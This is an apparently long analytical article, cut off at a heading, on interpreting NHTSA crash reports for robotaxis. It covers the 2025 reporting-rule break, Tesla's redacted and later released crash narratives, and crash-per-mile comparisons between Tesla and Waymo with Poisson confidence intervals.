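NHTSA estimates that companies will spend 19,208 hours a year on reports under the third version of the order, down from 31,319 under the second. Much of the drop comes from removing duplicate and empty reports, and NHTSA also expects experienced staff to fill in the form faster. The change in hours therefore doesn't measure how many crashes are no longer reported.

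### The break of 16 June 2025

Most of the crashes that dropped out of the files in 2025 were ones in which another vehicle hit a robotaxi and did little damage. Request No. 2 now excludes these crashes.

Suppose an operator reported 30 crashes a month in the spring of 2025, ten of them low-damage bumps of this kind. In July, with the same cars on the same streets, it would report 20. On a chart that continued through June without a break, this one-third drop would look like an improvement in safety, although the driving had not changed. If the operator had also enlarged its fleet by half that summer, it would again report 30 a month, and the chart would be flat.

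The new rules cannot be applied to the old reports to correct for this, because the archive records property damage only as yes, no or unknown. It does not show which crashes caused $1,000 of damage or less.

It would be more consistent to remove every crash in which another vehicle struck a stopped robotaxi from both sets of files, but that would also discard crashes that are still reportable. In September 2026, for example, a car rear-ended a Waymo waiting at a red light in Atlanta. According to the copy of the report on The Machine Record, a passenger in the Waymo alleged a moderate injury, and Waymo filed a monthly report.

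Counts of the more serious crashes are easier to compare between the two versions of the order, because both required companies to report them. This applies to deaths, transport to hospital and air bag deployments in both ADS and Level 2 crashes, but to tow-aways only in ADS crashes.

The category of crashes with vulnerable road users is almost the same in the second and third versions of the order. The second covered crashes that involved such a person, while the third requires that a vehicle struck them. If a robotaxi swerved round a pedestrian and hit a lamp post, the operator could have treated the crash as involving the pedestrian in 2024. In 2026 it could not report the crash as a strike on a pedestrian, but it would still have to report it because the robotaxi hit an object. There are probably few such cases, and most should be identifiable from the narratives.

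| Class of ADS crash | Can a reader join the old and new counts? |
|---|---|
| Death | Yes |
| Transport to hospital | Yes, but not by the injury label alone |
| Air bag deployment in any vehicle | Yes |
| Tow-away of any vehicle | Yes |
| Vulnerable road user | Nearly, after a check of the narratives |
| Injury without transport to hospital | No |
| Property damage only | No |
| All ADS crashes | No |

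Injuries without transport to hospital fail because Request No. 2 now leaves some of them out.

The injury labels changed too. In the archive, "serious" meant an injury that required hospitalisation or emergency treatment, "moderate" meant that someone sought other medical treatment, and "minor" meant that no one needed treatment. The new labels describe the injury and the hospital visit separately. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* describes a Tesla that drove over a pothole in Dallas in September 2026. One of its two passengers later alleged having sought medical care. The crash is labelled "minor w/ hospitalization", which the old definitions ruled out.

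Counting "serious" injuries before and after the break would therefore probably show a fall caused by the change in labels. The closest comparison is between the old "serious" class and all the new labels that include hospitalisation, whatever their first word. Even this is approximate, because the old class also included emergency treatment, and the pothole report shows that a company may apply the new label to an allegation that somebody merely sought care.

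It is safer to leave June 2025 out of any trend, because operators may have differed in which of that month's crashes they reported. The new rules began in the middle of the month, and monthly reports on June crashes were due on 15 July. If a car gently bumped a robotaxi on 5 June, the operator could argue that the report was no longer required by the time it was due. NHTSA could answer that the duty to report arose under the second version of the order and still applied.

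NHTSA's own charts also have a break, because the agency changed how it classifies crashes. It used to count a crash as an ADS crash if the vehicle was equipped with an ADS, but now goes by the system the company reported as engaged. If a car could run either kind of system and crashed while using the Level 2 one, the crash would have been in the ADS chart before and is in the Level 2 chart now.

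### Counts by operator

The most detailed recent count for any robotaxi operator covers Tesla. Motorhead, who writes a newsletter critical of the company, went through the latest NHTSA reports on 24 November 2026 and found 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes since July 2025. A safety monitor was in the car in 19 of them. The other 24 were driverless and all happened from May 2026 onwards, with three a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September.

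The newsletter's argument that Tesla's cars are getting less safe depends on mileage as well as on these counts. Anyone can easily check the counts against the files. Two of the 19 crashes with monitors caused injuries, one of which required hospitalisation. At least one of the driverless crashes also put somebody in hospital.

Tesla's total is unusually easy to interpret in one respect, because its Austin service opened in June 2025 and every crash in Motorhead's count therefore falls under the third version of the Order. Waymo and Zoox have been reporting since 2021, and Motorhead gives a combined figure of more than 2,700 crash reports for them. It uses the figure only to show that none of their narratives describes a remote operator driving at the time of the crash. The figure supports that point well but can't be used to rank the operators, because it combines two companies, counts reports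 rather than crashes, and includes almost four years in which companies had to report every scrape.

The most recent figure for Avride comes from NHTSA's defect investigators, who had identified 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin by May 2026, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. All 16 happened with a safety monitor in the driver's seat, and one caused a minor injury that did not require hospitalisation. Investigators choose crashes that bear on a suspected defect, so Avride may have reported others.

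| Operator | Period | Count | Known injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, with safety monitor | From July 2025 | 19 crashes | 2 crashes, 1 with hospitalisation |
| Tesla, driverless | May to September 2026 | 24 crashes | At least 1 crash, with hospitalisation |
| Avride, with safety monitor | To May 2026 | 16 crashes identified by investigators | 1 minor injury |
| Waymo and Zoox together | From 2021 | More than 2,700 reports | Not comparable across the 2025 break |

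The rows do not all cover the same period or use the same unit, and only the two Tesla rows come from a count of the same files by the same person. To compare Waymo or Zoox with Tesla, a reader would have to count that company's crashes since July 2025 in the ADS file, using the three steps above, and end the count in the same month as Tesla's.

The result would still mainly reflect the size of each fleet. Tesla's 43 crashes over 15 months work out at about 34 a year, or about 0.6 per cent of the roughly 5,425 ADS crashes a year that NHTSA expects from all companies. That share is very weak evidence of how well Tesla's cars drive.

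Severity counts also don't show who caused the harm. In the Atlanta crash of October 2026, a speeding car hit an SUV and then crossed the road into a Waymo that had stopped to let it pass. Two people in the speeding car went to the hospital. Waymo had to file a five-day report, and the crash carries the label "serious w/ hospitalization", just as it would if the Waymo had caused it.

### NHTSA's warnings about the data

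The most important warning NHTSA publishes with the files is that it has not adjusted the counts for fleet size or mileage, which companies do not have to report. The agency notes that one company could report more crashes than another because it operates more vehicles for many more miles.

In Los Angeles, for example, Waymo's crashes tripled as its fleet grew, but crashes per mile fell and most of the crashes were minor, as Enrico (2026) reported in October in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*. A headline about either the tripling or the falling rate would be accurate.

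NHTSA also warns that a company whose vehicles immediately send back detailed data, called telemetry, may report more crashes than one that waits to hear from customers or police. It therefore cautions against assuming that the reports are statistically representative of all crashes.

This matters most when comparing ADS crashes with Level 2 crashes. But NHTSA cautions that recording also varies between companies. One fleet might detect a light bumper scrape that another would miss.

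First reports are often incomplete. An operator may learn from its vehicle within seconds that an air bag has deployed, but not yet know whether the passengers were wearing seat belts or whether anyone was hurt.

NHTSA expects companies to update very few of the five-day ADS reports, so the first account will usually be the only one. It may leave out an injury that appeared the next day because the operator never heard about it, or include a passenger's allegation that turns out to be unfounded.

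NHTSA also warns that the totals in its website charts can exceed the number of crashes. Several companies may report the same crash with different details, and one vehicle may have hit two objects or suffered damage in several places. When the files lack enough information to match two reports, the charts count the crash twice.

Finally, old totals can change when companies correct reports that named the wrong type of system. The latest version of a report determines which file it belongs in, so a correction can move an old crash from one file to another. An operator's total for 2024 could change between two releases even if no one reports a new crash, so a published count should always give the date of the release it uses.

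## What individual crash reports reveal, and what companies may withhold

To learn how a particular crash happened, a reader needs the narrative, in which the company describes the crash in its own words, rather than a count of reports. A narrative is like a medical case report, in which a doctor describes a single patient. A case report can alert other doctors to an unknown side effect but can't show them how common it is. Similarly, a crash narrative can reveal a weakness in a driving system but not how often that weakness causes trouble.

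Tesla kept the narrative of every robotaxi crash it reported from the public until May 2026, when it opened 17 at once.

### The three fields a company can withhold

NHTSA lets companies claim three entries on the form as confidential business information (CBI): the automated system's version, whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain (ODD), and the narrative. They cannot claim confidentiality for anything else, because NHTSA reasons that police records and its own crash databases already make such facts widely available. The 2021 version of the Order had the same three exceptions, according to Inside Global Tech.

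The first two fields are also useful to outsiders. If an operator's cars hit the same kind of obstacle twice, the version names could show whether the company had changed its software in between. The ODD entry separates two kinds of failure. A car that hits a pole inside its ODD has failed in conditions its developer thought it could handle. If the car was outside its ODD, the more pressing question is why the system was running there.

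To claim confidentiality, the company ticks a box beside each field it wants to withhold. The form then hides the whole answer about the version or the ODD. In the narrative, the company must put brackets around the words it considers confidential, and the public version leaves out only those words. If it ticks the narrative box but forgets the brackets, the claim is invalid and NHTSA may publish the whole narrative. The company must also email the agency's Office of the Chief Counsel a letter giving its reasons, a certificate and two copies of the report, one complete and one redacted.

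NHTSA tells companies to keep their confidentiality claims narrow and warns that it may deny them. But it keeps any text a company brackets as confidential out of the public file until the Chief Counsel rules on the claim. A company that files the paperwork correctly can therefore hide a narrative for months, and it can bracket the entire text on the form.

The legal test comes from the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to government records but exempts confidential commercial information. In Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media, a 2019 case that the Order cites, the Supreme Court held that information counts as confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. The Order states that it gives no such assurance for the other fields.

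Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), a letter dated 9 March, asks NHTSA to keep confidential material that Tesla sent after the agency requested data on eight crashes reported under the Order. Tesla wrote that it customarily keeps such material private and that publication would cause "substantial competitive harm" by revealing what its software can do, what data its cars record and transmit, and how it investigates incidents.

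Those reasons are plausible for engineering data but harder to apply to a sentence about an SUV that rolled into a stopped car at a red light. The letter also shows that NHTSA was asking Tesla about individual crashes while the public could not read any account of how they had happened. A confidentiality claim keeps a narrative from the public, but NHTSA still receives the full text.

Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* supported the renewal of the Order in 2026 but objected that companies can redact potentially critical details from crash narratives. It argued that these narratives help researchers and the public understand how a crash occurred.

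### Tesla's 17 narratives

Starting with its first robotaxi crash in July 2025, Tesla withheld every crash narrative in full. The public file replaced each one with the same notice that the text "may contain" confidential business information. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* found that no other ADS operator had redacted all its narratives. Tesla argued that it would "suffer financial harm" if the narratives were published, because competitors could use the details to judge its progress.

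Tesla filed new versions of all 17 reports, which appeared in NHTSA's monthly release in mid-May 2026. The new versions dropped the confidentiality claims and left the narratives unredacted. Electrek mentioned no ruling by NHTSA, so the reason for the change is unclear. The crashes happened between July 2025 and March 2026, and all involved Model Y cars in Austin with a safety monitor aboard.

*Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) reproduces the narratives with their report numbers and speeds. The 17 crashes fall into the following groups.

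| What happened | Crashes | Tesla's speed | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another road user hit a stopped Tesla | 6 | 0 mph | Three vehicles from behind, a city bus, a motor scooter and a pedicab |
| Another vehicle hit a moving Tesla | 2 | 2 and 6 mph | An SUV from behind, and a car reversing the wrong way in a car park |
| The ADS hit a fixed object | 4 | 1 to 17 mph | A metal chain, a wooden pole and two kerbs |
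| The ADS hit a parked vehicle or trailer | 2 | 4 and 18 mph | The bed of a tow truck, and a trailer hitch sticking out into the street |
| The ADS hit an animal | 1 | 27 mph | A dog, which ran off |
| A remote operator hit a fixed object | 2 | 8 and 9 mph | A metal fence and a construction barricade |

Both remote-operator crashes began when a safety monitor asked for help. In July 2025 the ADS would not move forward, so a remote operator took over, turned left across the street, mounted the kerb and hit the fence. In January 2026 the monitor wanted help with navigation, and the remote operator drove the stopped car straight into the barricade. According to *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (2026), Tesla had told lawmakers a few months earlier that remote operators could drive its cars as long as they stayed under 10 mph. Both operators had kept to that limit,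 which presumably made the impacts milder but did not prevent them.

Two of the 17 reports record an injury. In one, the SUV hit the back of a Tesla that was waiting to merge from a right-turn lane, and the safety monitor later reported pain and sought medical evaluation. The other report, on the crash into the fence, lists a minor injury, but neither Electrek's version of the narrative nor Alvarez's mentions who was hurt.

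Electrek concluded that the ADS was not to blame for most of the crashes, but whether "most" is right depends on how the crashes are sorted. Other road users ran into the Tesla in eight of the 17, just under half. Adding the two crashes in which a remote operator was driving instead of the software brings the total to ten. That is a fair way to judge the software, but a crash by a Tesla employee should count against the company when judging its robotaxi service. The classification of the dog collision is also debatable. Alvarez put it among the contacts made by the ADS, although the dog ran into the car's path and the car slowed and steered away.

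### What the redaction had hidden

While the narratives were withheld, outsiders could see only coded fields such as the month, speed, object and injury. An earlier Electrek article, *Tesla's own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans*, used those fields to describe the crashes up to November 2025. The table compares some of its descriptions with the narratives released later, matched by month, speed and type of object.

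| Month | Description from the coded fields | What Tesla's narrative describes |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Hit a fixed object, causing a minor injury | A remote operator drove over a kerb into a fence |
| July 2025 | Collision with an SUV in a construction zone | One of two crashes in which an SUV hit the Tesla from behind |
| September 2025 | Collision with a cyclist | A pedicab clipped the mirror of a Tesla stopped at a red light |
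| September 2025 | Rear collision while backing, at 6 mph | Another car reversed into a Tesla that was driving forward |
| October 2025 | Incident at 18 mph | The Tesla's mirror caught a trailer hitch |
| November 2025 | Right-turn collision | A motor scooter hit the back of a Tesla stopped at a red light |

"Collision with a cyclist" is the most misleading of these. Most readers would picture a robotaxi hitting a person on a bicycle, but the narrative describes almost the reverse. The fence crash also misled readers, who had no reason to suspect that a person was steering.

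The codes were sometimes a better guide. When five more crashes appeared early in 2026, Autoblog's *Tesla Robotaxi Faces Fresh Safety Concerns After 5 New Crashes* reported a collision with a bus while the Tesla was stationary, and the narrative later described the same thing. But the article also listed a collision with a fixed object at 17 mph while the car was travelling straight. Uneven pavement had in fact punctured a tyre, and the flat tyre touched a kerb as the car pulled over.

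By then, *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) had already reported an estimate, based on all 14 crashes, that Tesla's robotaxis crashed nearly four times as often as human drivers. Nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA could check how many of those crashes other drivers had caused. Excluding the ones they had caused would not by itself have made the comparison fair, because human drivers' crash rates also include collisions that somebody else caused.

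Electrek, which had criticised the redactions for months, called them a self-inflicted wound. The unredacted narratives mostly helped Tesla on the question of blame, but they reflected poorly on the company's remote driving. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* opened with the two remote-operator crashes, which readers could not have identified from the public file a week earlier.

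### Tesla's reports since May 2026

Tesla has left the narratives unredacted in its later robotaxi reports. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) described four reports filed by mid-June. In two of them, another vehicle reversed into the Tesla. In the third, a Tesla entering a car park in Dallas drove into a thin metal chain at 5 mph, eight months after one in Austin had hit a chain at 6 mph during the same manoeuvre. Two such crashes are too few to establish a defect, but a safety engineer would want to investigate them. Someone reading only the coded fields would see two low-speed collisions with fixed objects and would not know that both objects were chains.

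The fourth report covers the Houston crash in the article's title. A Model Y had stopped at the end of a dead-end road. While a member of Tesla's remote staff was getting it out, it went onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. Tesla entered the driver type as remote for the first time, but the narrative is less clear. Tesla wrote that the ADS was "being supported remotely" but also that the operator "made contact" with the stump. Electrek reasonably took this to mean that a person was driving.

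*Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows* (Lambert, 2026) describes two more remote-operator crashes, both in August. In Dallas, a car stuck between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV touched the SUV at about 0.4 mph after a remote operator took control. In Austin, another car hit a dumpster in an alley at about 1 mph. Neither car had passengers.

Lambert also pointed out that every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports had ended in a collision. This is almost bound to be true, because Tesla has no crash to report when a remote operator frees a stuck car without hitting anything. Electrek acknowledged that Tesla does not publish the number of takeovers, so the five crashes could have come from fifty takeovers or fifty thousand.

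The five narratives are better evidence about how Tesla's service works. According to Motorhead, in four of them the car had stopped or could not continue by itself before a person took over. Tesla reported its system as "verified engaged" in all five. The Order's 30-second window means that can be correct, so readers cannot tell from the engagement field who was driving at the moment of impact.

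The Cybercab reports also describe very different crashes, which the total of eight does not show. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, found that four of the eight involved fully autonomous cars in Austin. In the other four, in Austin, Lehi, Philadelphia and Tampa, a person was supervising a version fitted with a steering wheel and brake pedal. Several crashes were trivial, such as one in which a car crossed a sidewalk and came off the kerb at 3 mph. But one collision with a passenger car happened at 53 mph, and its injury field reads "unknown".

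Tesla has not extended this openness to its Level 2 reports, which cover Autopilot and FSD (Supervised) in privately owned cars. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified three more deaths in those reports in November and questioned how much the public could learn from the redacted records. The narratives Tesla now makes public are mostly about minor crashes, while those for many fatal crashes remain redacted.

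### How other operators write their narratives

Waymo's narratives follow a fixed pattern. *NHTSA SGO crash report*, on the website Platform Aeronaut, reproduces one from October 2021. Waymo gives the time and city and says its car braked behind stopped traffic while approaching a right turn, and an SUV then hit it from behind. It adds that its Level 4 system was engaged and a test driver was in the driver's seat. The public version leaves out the day and the street names.

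Waymo fills some of those gaps itself. The data on its website include the date, location and zip code of its reported crashes, and Waymo (2025) corrected two entries that lacked these details. Outsiders can use this information to look for a police report or local news coverage and compare it with Waymo's account.

Waymo's older ADS reports, like Tesla's, include mistakes by human drivers. In August 2021, according to Platform Aeronaut, a Waymo operator took manual control after the ADS had pulled over, then moved into the driving lane and hit a pickup. In another report from that October, a test driver in manual mode tried to change lanes around a stopped car and hit a vehicle alongside. Platform Aeronaut lists the ADS as engaged in both crashes. Waymo's test drivers were in the cars, however, and the company told Senator Ed Markey in a February 2026 letter that its staff had not driven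 the cars remotely.

Waymo's letter described one narrow exception, as Electrek noted in its article on the Houston crash. Specially trained staff can prompt a stuck car to move forward at 2 mph, with the steering held at fixed angles, to clear a traffic lane. Waymo wrote that it had never used this function outside training.

Other operators, including Zoox, Avride and May Mobility, have also filed detailed accounts. Tesla's are usually shorter. The Machine Record reproduces Tesla's summary of the Dallas pothole crash, which gives the car's speed, about 29 mph, and places it near a work zone, but does not explain whether the ADS detected the pothole or tried to slow down. More detail does not make an operator safer, and it gives critics more to criticize.

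### What a reader can learn from a narrative

A narrative usually makes clear which vehicle moved into the other, what each was doing just before, how fast the robotaxi was going and whether a person had taken over. These details are enough to sort crashes by type, as in the table of Tesla's 17 crashes, and to notice when the same thing happens twice.

Crash reports are weaker evidence of why a crash happened. The company writes the narrative, often within days, and chooses what to leave out, while the other driver has no say in it. All 17 Tesla crashes happened with a safety monitor aboard, but in none of the narratives that Alvarez reproduced did Tesla describe the monitor trying to brake or steer. Perhaps no monitor tried, or perhaps Tesla saw no need to mention it. To find out why the software drove into a chain, an investigator would need the sensor data and the logs.

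A company can also contradict itself within a single report. In an Austin crash in June 2026, an SUV reversed into the front of a Tesla. Tesla wrote in the narrative that its car "came to a stop", but entered "Backing" in the field for the car's movement before the crash, as Electrek noticed. If the narrative is right, the crash belongs with those in which somebody hit a stopped robotaxi. If the field is right, both cars were reversing, possibly because the Tesla was trying to get out of the way.

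Corrections can also change how serious a crash appears. Tesla's first reports on the fence crash and the Austin chain crash wrongly recorded an air bag deployment and a tow, either of which would have classed a minor crash as serious.

### Not at fault, and not avoidable

The Order does not require operators to report who was at fault, so readers have to judge that for themselves. Many do it as an insurer would, by blaming the rear driver in a rear-end collision.

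Suppose a robotaxi brakes hard for a plastic bag and a van hits it from behind. An insurer would probably blame the van's driver for following too closely, and by the time the van was about to hit it, the robotaxi could not have prevented the impact. But most human drivers would not have braked for the bag, which would have avoided the crash. An agency looking for defects therefore needs to know about the braking.

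The most useful fact in such a narrative is therefore why the robotaxi stopped. Tesla gave an ordinary reason in all six crashes in which somebody hit its stationary car: a red light in four, a stop sign in one, and an oncoming vehicle in one. If those accounts are accurate, it is hard to see what the ADS should have done differently. But Tesla did not say how long the car had been waiting at the stop sign, and a car that hesitates longer than other drivers expect may be more likely to be hit from behind.

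The crash in the right-turn lane is harder to judge. The Tesla had stopped, then crept forward at up to 2 mph while still giving way. The driver behind may have seen it move, assumed it was going, and looked left for a gap in the traffic. Electrek asked whether the system's caution contributes to such crashes. It may, but human drivers also creep forward at junctions and sometimes get hit.

Before a November 2021 crash, the test driver of a Waymo took manual control and stopped because an SUV had begun to follow closely, according to a report from the contractor Transdev that Platform Aeronaut reproduces. The recorded speed is 0 mph, so in a table of coded fields the crash looks like any other collision with a stationary robotaxi.

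A missing explanation matters most when the crash is severe. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal crashes in which Teslas with driver assistance engaged were stationary in live traffic lanes. Tesla redacted its explanation of why the cars had stopped. These were Level 2 cars, so the crashes do not count against Tesla's robotaxis, but they show that "struck while stopped" can describe both a car waiting at a red light, where other drivers expect it, and a car standing in moving traffic, where it is a hazard.

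Comparing many reports can reveal patterns that a single report can't. If other drivers hit one operator's cars far more often than they hit human-driven cars on the same streets, the operator's driving style would be a likely reason, even if its cars were never legally at fault. To make that comparison, a researcher would need to know how far the cars had driven.

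## Crashes per mile: comparing operators with one another

NHTSA does not collect mileage under the Order, so anyone calculating a crash rate has to get the miles from another source, usually the company being evaluated, and then check that the crashes and miles cover the same cars, streets and dates. Several published rates use crashes and miles that are mismatched enough to change the result.

### Where the miles come from

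Waymo publishes the most data. The Safety Impact hub on its website lists its "rider-only" miles, meaning miles with no human driver in the car. The table compares the total through June 2026 with the total a year earlier, as EVMagz reported it.

| Area | Through June 2025 (million miles) | Through June 2026 (million miles) |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 46.39 | 92.12 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 29.88 | 82.42 |
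| Los Angeles | 16.46 | 67.10 |
| Austin | 3.22 | 21.06 |
| Atlanta | Not listed | 8.62 |
| Total | About 96 | 271.3 |

Waymo drove nearly two-thirds of these miles in the last 12 months, so older totals quickly become misleading. In January 2026, *Tesla's own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans* put Waymo's total at "over 25 million" miles. A month earlier, CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) had reported 127 million, about five times as many.

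The hub runs about three months behind because Waymo builds it on NHTSA's crash files. According to Waymo's release notes, the September 2025 update covered crashes through June and used files that NHTSA posted in mid-August. Readers can download the miles for each city and a list of crashes by their identifiers under the Order, so they can match the two without guesswork.

The hub's 271.3 million miles all come from five areas, although by July 2026 Waymo was also carrying riders in six other cities. The total also excludes miles driven with a Waymo specialist behind the wheel. Crashes from the excluded driving still go into NHTSA's ADS file, so dividing the number of Waymo reports in that file by the hub's mileage would overstate Waymo's crash rate.

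Tesla has released its mileage in pieces, and the pieces measure different things.

| Date | Miles | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | About 500,000 | Driving with a safety monitor, read off a chart in Tesla's earnings report |
| Early 2026 | About 800,000 | Electrek's extrapolation from the same earnings data |
| 22 July 2026 | 380,000 | Driving without a monitor |
| 3 September 2026 | 1 million | Driving without a monitor |
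| End of September 2026 | Just under 2 million | Driverless |
| 18 October 2026 | About 3.1 million | Apparently driverless |
| 2 December 2026 | 10 million | "Autonomous", with no further detail |

The July figure comes from Compton (2026), *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. The September figures come from Dow (2026), *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*, and 苏 (2026), *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*, a Tencent News article on Tesla's quarterly results that gives nearly 3.2 million kilometres. The October figure is weaker because it comes from a summary of Tesla's first robotaxi safety report, published that month. The summary, DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), appeared on a Chinese news site that says an AI model wrote it. Its total fits the growth in driverless miles, but the summary lists California among the places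 covered, where Tesla's service has a person at the wheel.

The December figure is the least useful because Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not tell whether it included supervised driving or road testing before the paid service began. Even "without a monitor" may not mean that no employee was watching. Dow notes that when Tesla first took monitors out of its cars, it put them in a car following behind. Tesla may count those miles as unsupervised, although a monitor in the following car could do much less than one in the robotaxi.

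Companies that test automated vehicles in California also report their test miles to the state. These filings provide almost no data on Tesla. According to EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers*, Tesla has logged 562 test miles there since 2016, compared with more than 13 million for Waymo before it got its commercial driverless permit. The filings do not include miles from Tesla's ride-hailing service in the state because it runs on a Level 2 system. Zoox's California filings cannot cover its Las Vegas rides. NHTSA's investigators gave no mileage for Avride, so its crash rate cannot be calculated.

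Waymo and Tesla publish their figures at different times, which also complicates comparisons between them. In October 2026, Elon Musk responded to a chart of driverless miles in Austin by saying the contest with Waymo had never been a real one. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) traced the chart to Robotaxi Tracker, a community project that collects the companies' own figures. The chart compared Tesla's latest week, 438,000 miles, with Waymo's weekly average of 406,000 for April to June. Nationally, Waymo averaged 3.9 million miles a week in those months, about seven times Tesla's best week.

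### Tesla's rate, worked in full

The best-known rate dates from February 2026, when press analyses divided 14 Tesla crashes by the estimated 800,000 miles:

14 ÷ 0.8 = 17.5 crashes per million miles, or one every 57,000 miles

Fourteen is a small number, and another stretch of the same driving could easily have produced ten crashes or twenty. If the underlying rate is constant and crashes happen independently, the number of crashes in a given distance follows a Poisson distribution. When the expected number is μ, the probability of seeing exactly k crashes is

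P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k ÷ k!

An exact 95 per cent interval gives the range of μ that is reasonably compatible with the observed count n. At the lower limit, n or more crashes would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time. At the upper limit, n or fewer would. Both limits can be written with the chi-squared distribution, χ²(probability; degrees of freedom):

lower limit = ½ × χ²(0.025; 2n)

upper limit = ½ × χ²(0.975; 2n + 2)

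For n = 14, the lower limit is ½ × 15.31 = 7.65 crashes and the upper limit is ½ × 46.98 = 23.49. Dividing by 0.8 million miles gives 9.6 to 29.4 crashes per million miles. In a spreadsheet, the lower limit of the rate is CHISQ.INV(0.025, 28)/2/0.8.

The interval accounts only for chance, not for error in the mileage. If the true mileage was 700,000, the rate would be 20, and at 900,000 it would be 15.6. Crashes also may not be independent. If a software version fails to detect thin chains, cars running it will keep hitting them until Tesla replaces the software, and such clusters make the real uncertainty wider than the calculated interval.

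Earlier estimates varied widely, partly because mileage announcements and crash reports arrive at different times. A thread on the Motley Fool's discussion board, *Tesla Austin "robotaxi"*, has "3 accidents in 7k miles" in its title. ArenaEV later reported four crashes in 250,000 miles, or 16 per million miles. A poster in the Motley Fool thread used seven crashes with the same mileage, which raised the rate to 28 per million. Electrek's list of crashes by month suggests that the counts differ because Tesla had four crashes in September 2025 and ArenaEV could see only one of them.

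| Crashes | Miles | Crashes per million miles | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7,000 | 429 | 88 to 1,252 |
| 4 | 250,000 | 16 | 4.4 to 41 |
| 7 | 250,000 | 28 | 11 to 58 |
| 9 | 500,000 | 18 | 8.2 to 34 |
| 14 | 800,000 | 17.5 | 9.6 to 29.4 |
| 24, all driverless | About 2 million | 12 | 7.7 to 17.9 |

The last row is the most current and uses the newsletter Motorhead's count of driverless crashes through September 2026. Tesla's driverless crash rate fell from about 18 per million miles through August to about six in September, which counts against Motorhead's argument that the company's robotaxis are becoming less safe. Driverless crashes did jump in August, but mileage grew faster. Tesla had 18 driverless crashes in about a million miles without monitors through the end of August, and six in nearly a million more miles in September.

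If the rate had been the same over both distances, a split at least as uneven as 18 crashes to six would occur only about 2 per cent of the time, so the improvement is probably real. But the evidence is fragile, because two September crashes that came to light late would raise that figure to nearly 8 per cent.

The same files cast doubt on Tesla's statement in July that its unsupervised miles had "zero notable incidents". Dow responded by citing the 17 crashes whose narratives Tesla had made public in May, but all of those happened with a monitor aboard. The relevant crashes are the six driverless ones that Tesla reported for May and June, plus any from the first three weeks of July. Tesla did not say what would make an incident notable.

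### A Waymo rate to set beside it

The fairest Waymo fleet to compare with Tesla's is the one in Austin. According to EVXL, Bloomberg reported in early 2026 that Waymo had about 200 cars there and had reported about 50 incidents. The mileage has to be estimated. Waymo drove 17.8 million rider-only miles in Austin between July 2025 and June 2026. At 406,000 miles a week, it drove about 5.3 million of them in the last three months, which leaves 12.6 million for July to March. If weekly mileage grew steadily, Waymo had driven about 9.4 million of those by the end of January, when Tesla's count of 14 ends.

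Fifty crashes in 9.4 million miles is a rate of 5.3 per million miles, with an exact interval of 3.9 to 7.0. Tesla's rate of 17.5 is 3.3 times as high.

The ratio needs an interval of its own. The two fleets had 64 crashes between them, and Tesla drove 0.8 million of the combined 10.2 million miles. With equal crash rates, Tesla would have had about 8 per cent of the crashes. It had 14 of the 64, or 22 per cent. The exact binomial interval for that share, p, runs from 12.5 to 34.0 per cent, and this converts to a ratio of rates:

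ratio = p ÷ (1 − p) × (9.4 ÷ 0.8)

The result is 1.7 to 6.0. Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation for Tesla's higher rate.

The weak point is the count of 50, which is rounded and may not start in July 2025. If it starts with Waymo's first driverless miles in Austin, the matching mileage is about 12.7 million, Waymo's rate falls to about 4 per million, and the ratio rises to 4.4, with an interval of 2.3 to 8.1. A reader could settle this by counting Waymo's Austin crashes in the ADS file, leaving out those with a specialist aboard, and stopping in the month Waymo's published miles end.

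Tesla's newer driverless rate of 12 crashes per million miles is 2.3 times Waymo's 5.3, and the interval for that ratio is 1.3 to 3.7. The comparison is helped by the fact that neither fleet had anyone in the car to prevent a crash, but it is weakened because Waymo's count is older and Tesla's driverless miles come from several cities. I take this as a sign that the gap may be narrowing.

 

Much larger ratios are in circulation. The poster in the Motley Fool thread compared Tesla's seven crashes in 250,000 miles with 234 Waymo incidents in 128 million miles and got a ratio between about 9 and 24. The 128 million miles are roughly Waymo's total since 2020, but the 234 incidents appear to cover a much shorter period, since Waymo and Zoox have filed more than 2,700 reports between them since 2021. If all 234 came from July to September 2025, when Waymo drove about 31 million miles, its rate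 would be 7.5 per million miles instead of 1.8, and the ratio would drop from 15 to under 4. The poster warned that the comparison was very rough and that neither company's rate was likely to stay constant.

Academic studies are little help in comparing operators, because most compare a single operator with human drivers. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues did this for 7.1 million Waymo miles in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (2023). They all worked for Waymo, which had the mileage data.

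### Do Tesla's robotaxis crash four times as often as people?

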